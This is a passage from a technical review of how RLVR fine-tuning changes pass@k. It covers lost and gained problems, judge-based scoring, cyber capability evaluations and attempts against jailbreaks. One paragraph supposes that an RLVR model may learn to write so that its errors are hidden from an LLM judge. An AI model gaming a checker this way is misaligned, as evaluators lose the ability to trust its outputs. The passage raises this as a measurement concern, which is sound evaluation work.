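This result is less informative than it looks. With 128 samples, pass@128 counts the problems solved at least once, so removing every problem that a model lost must leave only its gains. Removing problems that both models solved also can't change the number of gains or losses. The test shows that the remaining problems produce no crossing at any smaller k, but it can't show why the 33 were lost.

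The answers are better evidence about the cause. Of DeepScaleR's 4,224 attempts at its locked problems, 99.1% ended with a marked final answer, so few failures came from running out of tokens. On the median locked problem, 51% of the attempts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on the median of 45 comparably hard problems that the model still solved. Yang could identify the base model's most common wrong answer for 29 of the locked problems, and it was also DeepScaleR's most common wrong answer on 14 of them.

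One locked problem asks for the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point within a taxicab distance of 3/5 from any corner (the sum of the distances along the three edge directions). Each corner region has a volume of 9/250, so subtracting all eight leaves 178/250, or 89/125. But neighbouring regions overlap slightly, so the correct answer is 179/250. The base model found it once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never found it, and 125 of its 128 attempts gave 89/125. One attempt identified a point that lay in two of the regions, but then treated the regions as probably not interfering with each other and returned to 89/125.

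The log-odds identity describes this kind of dominant wrong answer. But Yang matched the comparison problems on how often the base model solved them, not on how concentrated its wrong answers were. The evidence therefore shows that locked problems end with a dominant wrong answer, but not that having one beforehand makes a problem more likely to lock.

### Starting from part of a correct solution

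Yang next asked whether ProRL failed because it began these problems badly. The experiment used ProRL's 22 locked problems from an earlier test with a 16k-token limit. Yang first sampled each problem many more times, and for half of the new samples turned off the top-p cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. ProRL still had no success on 13 problems after 4,352 attempts at each. It solved the other nine at least once, so its success rate on them was above zero despite the original 256 failures.

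For nine of the problems that remained locked, new samples from the base model included a complete correct solution. Yang gave ProRL prefixes of different lengths from each solution and let it continue 32 times from each prefix. One solution was too short for the two longest prefixes.

| Tokens of the correct solution supplied | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 each |
| 512 | 2 of 288 |
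| 2,048 | 6 of 256 |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 |

Even with 4,096 tokens, ProRL reached the right answer in only 17% of its continuations, and 32 of the 44 successes came from a single problem. It failed on five of the nine problems from every starting point. Yang concludes that training had reinforced the wrong path throughout the solution, not just at its first step.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The median length of the nine solutions was 5,813 tokens, so a 4,096-token prefix typically left almost a third of the solution to be written, which may have included the hardest step. Running the base model from the same prefixes would test whether training caused the low success rate. If the base model also failed to finish, the cause would be the difficulty of the problems and not the training.

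### Changing the training to test the explanation

If training on well-solved problems causes the loss, leaving them out should prevent it. Yuan and colleagues trained separate models, each using only groups of eight solutions with a particular number correct. Training on groups with none correct raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult tests, while training on groups with more correct solutions tended to lower it, and by more as the number rose. But the mix of rewards and penalties also changes with the number of correct solutions, from all penalties at zero to all rewards at eight, so either the choice of problems or the absence of rewards could explain the gain.

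W-REINFORCE, Zhu and colleagues' method, trains on every problem but gives correct samples a smaller reward. It is the gentler algorithm in Yuan and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints over 20 epochs. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, GRPO lowered pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 74.4% to 72.0%, while W-REINFORCE raised it to 75.1%. On MATH, the scores were 96.7% for the base model, 94.7% for GRPO and 96.6% for W-REINFORCE. Weaker rewards therefore removed almost all of the loss in these runs, as expected from the example with methods A and B.

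Yuan and colleagues used the same base model and training set but found that W-REINFORCE removed only part of the loss. They also tried two changes to W-REINFORCE. One leaves out groups with six or more correct solutions. The other, their own Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each group by its average sensitivity, calculated at k = 16. Groups with no correct solutions get 67% of the weight, those with one get 23%, and those with four or more get none.

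| Training method | Pass@1, MATH-500 | Pass@256, MATH-500 | Pass@256, OlympiadBench | Pass@256, Minerva | Pass@256, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 53.3 |
| REINFORCE | 75.5 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.5 | 94.4 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 53.3 |
| W-REINFORCE without groups of 6–8 correct | 73.6 | 96.0 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 53.3 |
| Gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

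Gating matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. Its only sizeable lead was on AIME 2025, where ten points is three problems, so it mostly prevented losses rather than solving new problems. It also lost some accuracy on single attempts. For example, its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

Leaving out the easiest groups is the simpler test, and it recovered most of the loss on OlympiadBench and nearly all of it on Minerva. Less training can't easily explain the OlympiadBench result, because the ordinary W-REINFORCE run had a similar pass@1 there after ten epochs (37.3%, against 37.9% without the easy groups) but a pass@256 that was 2.3 points lower. On Minerva, leaving out these groups also reduced pass@1 by almost four points. With one training run per method, differences of about a point may be noise.

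Zhou's experiments complicate the explanation that training misses rare successes, because leaving out hard problems also helped. Zhou's main method keeps the model close to its base on problems the base model failed eight times. In one run on the 3,000 problems Zhou grouped by difficulty, it reached a pass@256 of 73.2%, compared with 68.4% for GRPO. When Zhou instead left the failed problems out of training, which removed about 70% of the training set, pass@256 was still 70.5%, and pass@1 rose from 25.0% to 26.7%. If missed rare successes were the main cause of the loss, removing every chance to reward them should have made it worse.

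Any change that limits how far the model moves from its base may provide part of the benefit. Stopping Zhou's GRPO run at step 300 gave a pass@256 of 70.2%, and keeping the model close to its base on a random 70% of problems gave 69.7%. Penalizing movement away from the base on every problem gave 70.3% but lowered pass@1 to 23.8%. These are single runs too, and none of the simpler changes matched the targeted method.

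Varying the group size tests more directly whether missed successes matter. At a success rate of 0.01, 96% of groups of four contain no correct solution, compared with 85% of groups of 16. Yet in Yang's GRPO runs, the estimated loss at k = 4,096 was no smaller with groups of 16 than with groups of four. The uncertainty in both estimates is larger than the difference between them, and the range of group sizes is narrow. Even groups of 64 would contain no correct solution more than half the time at that success rate, so a decisive test would need groups of several hundred.

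## Does a loss at large k mean that the model has lost an ability?

A loss at large k means that fine-tuning has made the model much less likely to solve certain problems under the test's settings, but it doesn't prove that the model can no longer solve them. In a finite sample, a tiny success rate looks the same as zero, and a different prompt or temperature may let the model solve the problem again. Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR ever lets a model solve problems that its base model could not.

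### The case that RLVR adds nothing new

Yue and colleagues think the crossing shows that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without giving it new ones. They argue that if training taught new reasoning, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model when both get many attempts, but in most of their comparisons it solved fewer.

They also used perplexity to test whether the base model could have written the RLVR model's solutions. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a high average probability to each token of a text. For two AIME 2024 problems, they took 16 solutions from each model and calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the RLVR model's solutions were in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so the RLVR model's solutions were typical of what the base model writes. In another test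 on ten problems, the base model's perplexity on the RLVR model's solutions fell as RLVR training went on.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, though, so it can be low even when the model is very unlikely to take a decisive step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives one of them a probability of one in a million instead of near certainty. The solution's perplexity rises by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution.

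### Problems gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted how many problems eight RLVR models gained and lost. Gained problems are those that only the RLVR model solved at least once, and lost problems are the locked ones. Most models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at each problem in science, code, logic, language and factual knowledge. OLMo-2-1B was tested only on mathematics, with 256 attempts at each problem.

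| RLVR model | Problems | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 3,404 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 3,404 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 3,404 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3,404 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,950 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,950 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1,547 | 761 | 83 | 104 |
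| OVR-7B (visual mathematics) | 1,304 | 781 | 3 | 4 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the last three results could be due to chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time for OLMo and about a third of the time for Phi-4. The two 14B models also had small net losses, of 15 and 7 problems out of 2,950.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems in two ways, with SFT and with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm. Across five tests (excluding AIME 2024), with 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model gained 97 problems and lost 46, while the DAPO model gained 45 and lost 110. The base model could therefore learn to solve more problems. But with SFT the model had written solutions to imitate, whereas with DAPO it had to find its own.

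### How many right answers are guesses?

Some of the base models' rare successes may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a success rate of 0.001 and a pass@k of 1 − 0.999^k. At k = 1,024, that is about 64%, or about 19 of 30 problems. The table also shows the score when a model can't solve a problem and guesses in only some of its attempts.

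| Share of attempts that are random guesses | k = 128 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0% | 64.1% | >99.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 9.7% | 55.9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.9% |

Guessing could therefore make the pass@k curves cross even if no ability changed. For example, if neither model can solve a problem, but the base model guesses at random and the RLVR model gives the same wrong answer in 99% of its attempts, the base model's pass@1,024 is 63 points higher.

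Wu and colleagues found that at k = 8,192, ProRL's base model solved 28 AIME 2024 problems and ProRL solved 25. This difference is weak evidence about reasoning, because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999 and random guessing would be expected to solve all 30 problems at that k. However, 48 of the 56 mathematics problems that version 1 of ProRL lost came from Minerva and OlympiadBench, whose answers are not limited to that range.

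Yue and colleagues tried to remove guessable problems from AIME 2024. They had the base model answer each problem directly, without reasoning, and dropped those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The pass@k curves for the remaining 18 problems showed a similar pattern. The AIME 2024 solutions they checked by hand also came from these 18 problems.

### Checking the reasoning as well

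Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a check into the metric in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their CoT-Pass@K (for "chain of thought") counts a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. It uses the usual unbiased estimator, but c is the number of samples that pass both tests.

Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model, with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RLVR model and in some cases overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised its answers. The two models were closer on MATH-500 and AMC23, and RLVR brought no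 improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from DAPO's training problems, which all had integer answers.

The AIME results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It assessed each solution several times, and Wen and colleagues reported separate scores for accepting a solution when any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable. They also read cases where a model had a small positive pass@k but a CoT-Pass@K of zero, and agreed with the judge that the solutions contained critical errors.

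That check covers valid solutions that the judge rejected, but not flawed ones that it accepted. Wrongly accepted solutions might raise the RLVR model's score more if that model has learned to write in a way that hides errors from the judge. Wrongly rejected solutions would mostly lower the score of whichever model depends on rare successes. If the judge rejects half of the valid solutions to a problem with p = 0.001, the measured score at k = 1,024 falls from 64% to 40%. For a problem with p = 0.05, the score hardly changes.

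Wen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a model to judge the reasoning is a key limitation. They also found that RLVR does not eliminate flawed reasoning. After 400 training steps, the model answered many training problems correctly almost every time, but for the median problem in this group, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers.

The paper offers a theorem to explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does, it earns a higher reward on average, so GRPO makes it more likely. But the theorem assumes that each group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover the hard problems on which every attempt in a group fails, which matter most at large k.

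Coding problems don't need a judge, since a program rarely passes every test by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench at k up to 1,024. Wu and colleagues found almost no difference between the same two models at k = 2,048. Relative to the base model, AceReason gained five problems and lost six on version 5, and gained one and lost two on version 6. The lead may disappear with more attempts, or the two teams may have used different settings.

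### ProRL and its critics

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained ProRL, argue that longer RLVR on more domains can expand what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA team thinks earlier runs may have covered only one domain and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports more than 3,000 training steps across five domains, with sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL's results as mixed, since the model's abilities kept expanding on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

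Critics object to the choice of checkpoints in the ProRL paper. Its base model had already been fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison can't separate what pretraining made possible from what those solutions added. Its intermediate checkpoint comes from too late in training to show where the base model's pass@k curve first crosses that of an early RLVR checkpoint. To show that training expanded the model's abilities, later checkpoints would have to raise pass@k above its value at that first crossing, but the final checkpoint mostly seems to fall below the intermediate one at very large k.

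The ProRL paper's opening figure uses pass@16, which may be too small a k to reveal a loss. In Yang's test, the estimated curves for ProRL and its base model crossed at k = 25, so ProRL would still have been ahead at k = 16.

Wu and colleagues' counts don't show a net benefit from the newer version either. Version 2 gained 12 more problems than version 1 but also lost 12 more, so both had a net loss of 127. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps ProRL's improvement stalled or even began to reverse.

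The best evidence for ProRL comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that is not in the table of gains and losses. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL on these puzzles separately.

| Puzzle | Base, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with 20 vertices | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
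| One-dimensional grid puzzles | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Dice probabilities | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |
| Counting legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

ProRL kept its lead on the first three puzzles and lost it on the last two. Its lead on Boxnet hardly narrowed between 2,048 and 16,384 attempts, so Boxnet is the clearest case of expansion here. Ring-Zero, the trillion-parameter run in which pass@1024 rose early, also suggests that RLVR can sometimes raise pass@k at large k.

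### Gains hidden by a falling average

Yuan and colleagues argue that RLVR may have taught a model something even if its average pass@256 falls, because losses can outnumber real gains. In their 20-epoch run, the model lost 152 problems and gained 38.

But only three of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the lost ones. Five successes are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains.

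The base model never solved 265 of the problems, but the trained model solved 68 of these at two or more consecutive checkpoints, out of six evaluated. Yuan and colleagues consider such repeated successes much harder to attribute to luck. But a problem with a constant success rate of 0.002 would have about a 50% chance of meeting this condition, so the model may have been able to solve many of the 68 before training.

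Their restricted training is more direct evidence. It used only groups with no correct solution and raised pass@256 above the base model's. They conclude that RLVR can expand the set of problems a model solves, and that further training on problems it already solves hides the gain.

However, many such groups come from problems that the model could already solve within 256 attempts. These groups also contain no correct solution to reward, so training on them can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. The gain must come from shifting probability to other solutions that the model could already produce, though perhaps very rarely.

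### A success rate of zero, or one too small to sample?

Whether a model has an ability depends on how small a success rate still counts as being able to solve a problem. If any rate above zero counts, language models can solve almost anything, because a model normally assigns every token a probability above zero and so has some chance of writing any solution that fits within the token limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution.

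Sampling settings can reduce a solution's probability to exactly zero. With a top-p of 0.95, for example, the model can never write a solution that needs one of the discarded tokens. Changing the setting makes the solution possible again without changing the weights.

Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as accessible when the model's success rate on it exceeds a threshold, such as 0.001. Training that raises the success rate from 0.000001 to 0.1 makes the problem accessible by this definition, even though the base model could in principle have written the same solution. At the lower rate, a model needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with seven at the higher rate.

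In the graph-colouring result, ProRL seems to have gained a new ability when the number of attempts is small, but much less so when it is large. With four attempts per problem, the base model solved 0.1% of the problems and ProRL solved 98%, but with 4,096 attempts the base model solved 90%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes, as a practical criterion, that the boundary has moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts. The reverse criterion would count an ability as lost if previously solved problems became unsolvable, but only for that number of attempts. Even 8,192 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.04%.

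Yang sampled more attempts at ProRL's 22 locked problems, and ProRL eventually solved nine of them. Its success rate on those nine had dropped sharply, but not to zero. For any realistic number of attempts, ProRL has lost the ability to solve the other 13 under the settings that Yang used.

### Ability and the conditions that bring it out

Some apparent differences in ability come from the required answer format. Wu and colleagues found that the Reasoning Gym checker would have rejected correct answers from the base model because the model wrote fractions in a different notation, put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, or used exponents in a prime factorisation. ProRL had trained on these puzzles and usually followed the expected format. The researchers clarified the prompts and accepted equivalent formats before comparing the models. Yuan and colleagues found that a more lenient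 rule for locating the final answer raised the base model's score on every test. They attribute part of the gain from short RLVR runs to better instruction following.

The measured loss also depends on temperature and token limits. Yue and colleagues found that their base model did worse at temperatures above 1.0 while the RLVR model stayed fairly stable, so a test at a high temperature would favour the RLVR model. In Yang's comparison, a limit of 8,000 tokens hid a loss that appeared at 32,000.

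Even a large gain in pass@1 may not require training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes sampling from a base model's "power distribution", which raises the probability of each complete solution to a power, favouring the most likely ones. Sampled this way, the base model matched and sometimes beat a model trained with reinforcement learning on pass@1, without further training. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that brief fine-tuning towards this distribution, without any checker or reward, also raised pass@k. A rise in pass@k can therefore reflect better use of abilities the model already had.

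Even after RLVR, a rise in pass@k can be read as drawing out knowledge the model already had. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through RLVR on grade-school mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, but they still concluded that the model had the knowledge before RLVR. Simple classifiers they trained to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. If both a fall and a rise in pass@256 can count as evidence that RLVR adds no ability, pass@256 alone can't settle whether it does.

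Other evidence from model internals suggests the opposite. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RLVR but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviours. However, a new feature doesn't show that the model can solve new problems, and an unchanged classifier for mistakes doesn't rule out changes elsewhere in the model.

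Experiments with artificial tasks can test for new abilities more directly, because researchers choose which skills the model practises. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. After reinforcement learning, they could handle problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and expressions with unfamiliar structures.

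*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this. Reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five subproblems if SFT had included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the subproblems separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

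*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested harder tasks that also required an operation missing from training, such as splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension, and found that practice on the basic skills helped little. In these experiments, reinforcement learning was better at extending and combining existing skills than at supplying missing ones. Extending and combining skills still does more than make known solutions more frequent, because a new combination can solve problems that the model almost never solved before.

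## Which k should an evaluation use?

An evaluation should set k to the number of attempts the model will get in practice. A chatbot gets one attempt if the user takes its first answer. A program that writes patches and runs them against a test suite can make as many attempts as its compute budget allows. The choice of k can change which model looks better, because a fine-tuned model may beat its base model at k = 16 and trail it at k = 256.

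### Matching k to the use

Pass@1 matters most where nobody can check an answer or wait for another. A loss at k = 256 doesn't affect users who will never make that many attempts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, by Barakat and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons why pass@1 still matters in practice: limits on time and cost, checkers that don't cover every request, and the need for a good single answer to fall back on.

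With a reliable checker, a program can stop at the first correct solution, so k is only the maximum number of attempts. The next table applies this to the earlier 100-problem example, in which fine-tuning left the model unable to solve six problems.

| Model | Maximum attempts | Problems solved | Average attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16 | 84.4% | 5.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 16 | 87.8% | 3.7 |
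| Base model | 256 | 99.9% | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 256 | 94.0% | 19.4 |
| Fine-tuned for 16 attempts, then base | 256 | 99.9% | 9.8 |

The fine-tuned model solves more problems in fewer attempts than the base model when the limit is 16, but at a limit of 256 it solves fewer problems and needs more attempts, because it makes 256 attempts on each of the six problems it can't solve. A developer who keeps the base model can switch to it after the fine-tuned model fails 16 times on a problem. This solves as many problems as the base model alone, in fewer attempts.

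Checker errors limit how large k can usefully be. Suppose a checker accepts one in every 1,000 wrong solutions. The first solution it accepts is correct 99% of the time if p = 0.1, 50% if p = 0.001, and 9% if p = 0.0001. Extra attempts therefore help only on problems where the model's success rate is well above the checker's error rate.

### Dangerous tasks that an attacker can retry

For dangerous capabilities, k should reflect how many attempts an attacker could make. Someone attacking a private copy of a program can make thousands of attempts unnoticed and see at once when one works. Someone attacking a closely monitored network may get only one or two.

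A test with few attempts is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with many. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, its success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A model with a success rate of 0.1% per attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding within five attempts but a 63% chance within 1,000.

Developers describe such tests in system cards, the safety documents published with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the number of attempts for two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench covers 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, a JavaScript engine, and combines five attempts into a score for each. The model gets full credit for a vulnerability if any attempt lets it run code of its choice. Otherwise, its score is the share of 16 steps towards that goal that it achieved in at least one attempt. Astra scored 100%, although OpenAI thinks earlier exposure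 to the vulnerabilities may have inflated the result.

In the other test, SRE-Bench, models must figure out how 262 compiled programs work without seeing their source code. OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%.

The card also includes results from Irregular, a security company that tested both models on ten long hacking tasks. Astra solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27%. Astra's nine solved tasks are a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do than the 59%, which better reflects a single attempt. But OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts Irregular made, so readers can't tell which k "at least once" corresponds to.

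Scores on the same test can also come from different numbers of attempts. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with three trials per setting. If a model exploits a vulnerability in 30% of attempts, it has a 66% chance of doing so within three attempts and an 83% chance within five.

Agents use tools over many steps, and one long run can contain many retries, so the number of attempts doesn't fully measure effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) plots success against the total number of tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. AISI and Irregular also found that newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones, so a small fixed budget can understate progress between models.

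According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, extra compute helped most where agents could get feedback by checking their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's performance levelled off within the standard budget. A risk evaluation should therefore state the token limit for each attempt, the number of attempts and the feedback the model received.

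### Counting only reliable successes

At large k, a problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts counts almost as much as one it always solves. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi and colleagues make the required reliability explicit with Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. In the 100-problem example, fine-tuning lowers Cover@0.01 from 100% to 94% and raises Cover@0.5 from 40% to 80%.

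Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models. Model A solves each problem in half of its attempts, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Cover@0.4 is 100% for A and 50% for B, but Cover@0.6 is 0% for A and still 50% for B.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

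These are the same weights that explained why pass@k curves cross. They shift towards τ = 0 as k grows. At k = 1 all the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve.

Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged over the problems. It equals the mean of p^k, which is also a weighted average of Cover@τ:

pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτ^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

As k grows, these weights move towards τ = 1, so pass^k rewards near-perfect reliability. Model A has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%, while model B scores 50% on both. In the 100-problem example, fine-tuning raises pass^8 from 6.7% to 34.2%. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 40 problems whose success rate rose from 0.8 to 0.98, a change that added nothing to pass@256.

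Pass^k suits systems that have to work every time, such as an agent that issues refunds. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, points out that an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time is not reliable at it. Such an agent has only a 17% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

OpenAI applies the same logic to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The attacker's pass@n is therefore one minus the defender's pass^n.

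Small improvements in resisting each attack make a large difference on this measure. In a separate test, OpenAI found that the average rate of resisting malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, the probability of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%.

How reliable a model must be can also change which training method looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five published RLVR methods and tested the models on integration problems from Reasoning Gym and five kinds of mathematics problems from OMEGA. The test problems were of different kinds from the training problems.

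| Method | Reasoning Gym, pass@1 | Reasoning Gym, Cover@0.2 | Reasoning Gym, Cover@0.8 | OMEGA, pass@1 | OMEGA, Cover@0.2 | OMEGA, Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
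| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

On Reasoning Gym, GRPO ranks first at pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but third at Cover@0.8. KL-Cov, which adds a penalty to prevent entropy collapse, ranks first at Cover@0.8. On OMEGA, GSPO is third at pass@1, fifth at Cover@0.2 and second at Cover@0.8. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Neither of these thresholds can reveal a loss at large k. In the 100-problem example, Cover@0.2 is 80% both before and after fine-tuning. To see the six lost problems, an evaluator needs a threshold of 0.02 or less and hundreds of samples per problem to tell which success rates are above it.

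### How the size of a task moves the crossing

The k at which two models' pass@k curves cross also depends on how the evaluator divides the work into problems. Suppose a base model adds any given pair of five-digit numbers correctly in 35% of attempts. After fine-tuning, the model gets 99.98% of these additions right on every attempt and never gets the rest right. The base model's pass@k overtakes the fine-tuned model's at k = 20.

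Now suppose each problem consists of ten randomly chosen additions, and the model has to get all ten right. The base model's success rate drops to 0.35¹⁰, or about 0.00003, while the fine-tuned model still solves 99.8% of the problems.

| Additions per problem | Base model's success rate | Fine-tuned model's score at any k | Base model overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 99.98% | k = 20 |
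| 2 | 0.12 | 99.96% | k = 60 |
| 5 | 0.0053 | 99.90% | k = 1,312 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 99.80% | k ≈ 225,000 |

With the same models, an evaluator who stopped at k = 1,024 would find a crossing on problems with one or two additions but not on problems with five or ten. Not finding a crossing on long tasks, such as whole programming projects, is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has preserved every skill involved.

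Each problem in an evaluation should be the smallest piece of work that a user can check and retry. If a checker marks each addition separately, the base model needs about 29 attempted additions on average to complete all ten, compared with about 36,000 attempts at the whole set if the checker marks only the set.

### Training a model for pass@k

A developer who worries about losses at large k could train the model to maximise pass@k instead of pass@1. But this can lower pass@1, as in the earlier toy case with one easy and one hard problem. Barakat and colleagues prove that pass@1 can fall even though the two goals never conflict on any individual problem.

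Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the score fastest. For one problem, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by the sensitivity k(1 − p)^(k−1), so both point the same way. The two can conflict only when training averages over problems of different difficulty.

Let a be the inner product of a problem's pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient of all the problems. It is negative if improving that problem tends to lower average pass@1. Then

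inner product of the pass@k and pass@1 gradients = mean of k(1 − p)^(k−1) × a.

Suppose nine easy problems have p = 0.9 and a = 1, and one hard problem has p = 0.05 and a = −2. At k = 1 the mean is +0.7. At k = 8 the easy problems have almost no weight, so the mean is −1.1. A small enough training step that raises pass@8 will then lower pass@1. If improving the hard problem also helped the others, the two scores could rise together.

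Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 held-out MATH problems. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

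Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of error of 0.49 points. A developer who looked only at pass@8 would have missed the drop in pass@1.

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosis but unsuitable as a training objective. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k shows that a model can find correct answers but gives them low probability. As a training objective, pass@k gives no signal when every sample is wrong and almost none when the model is already reliable.

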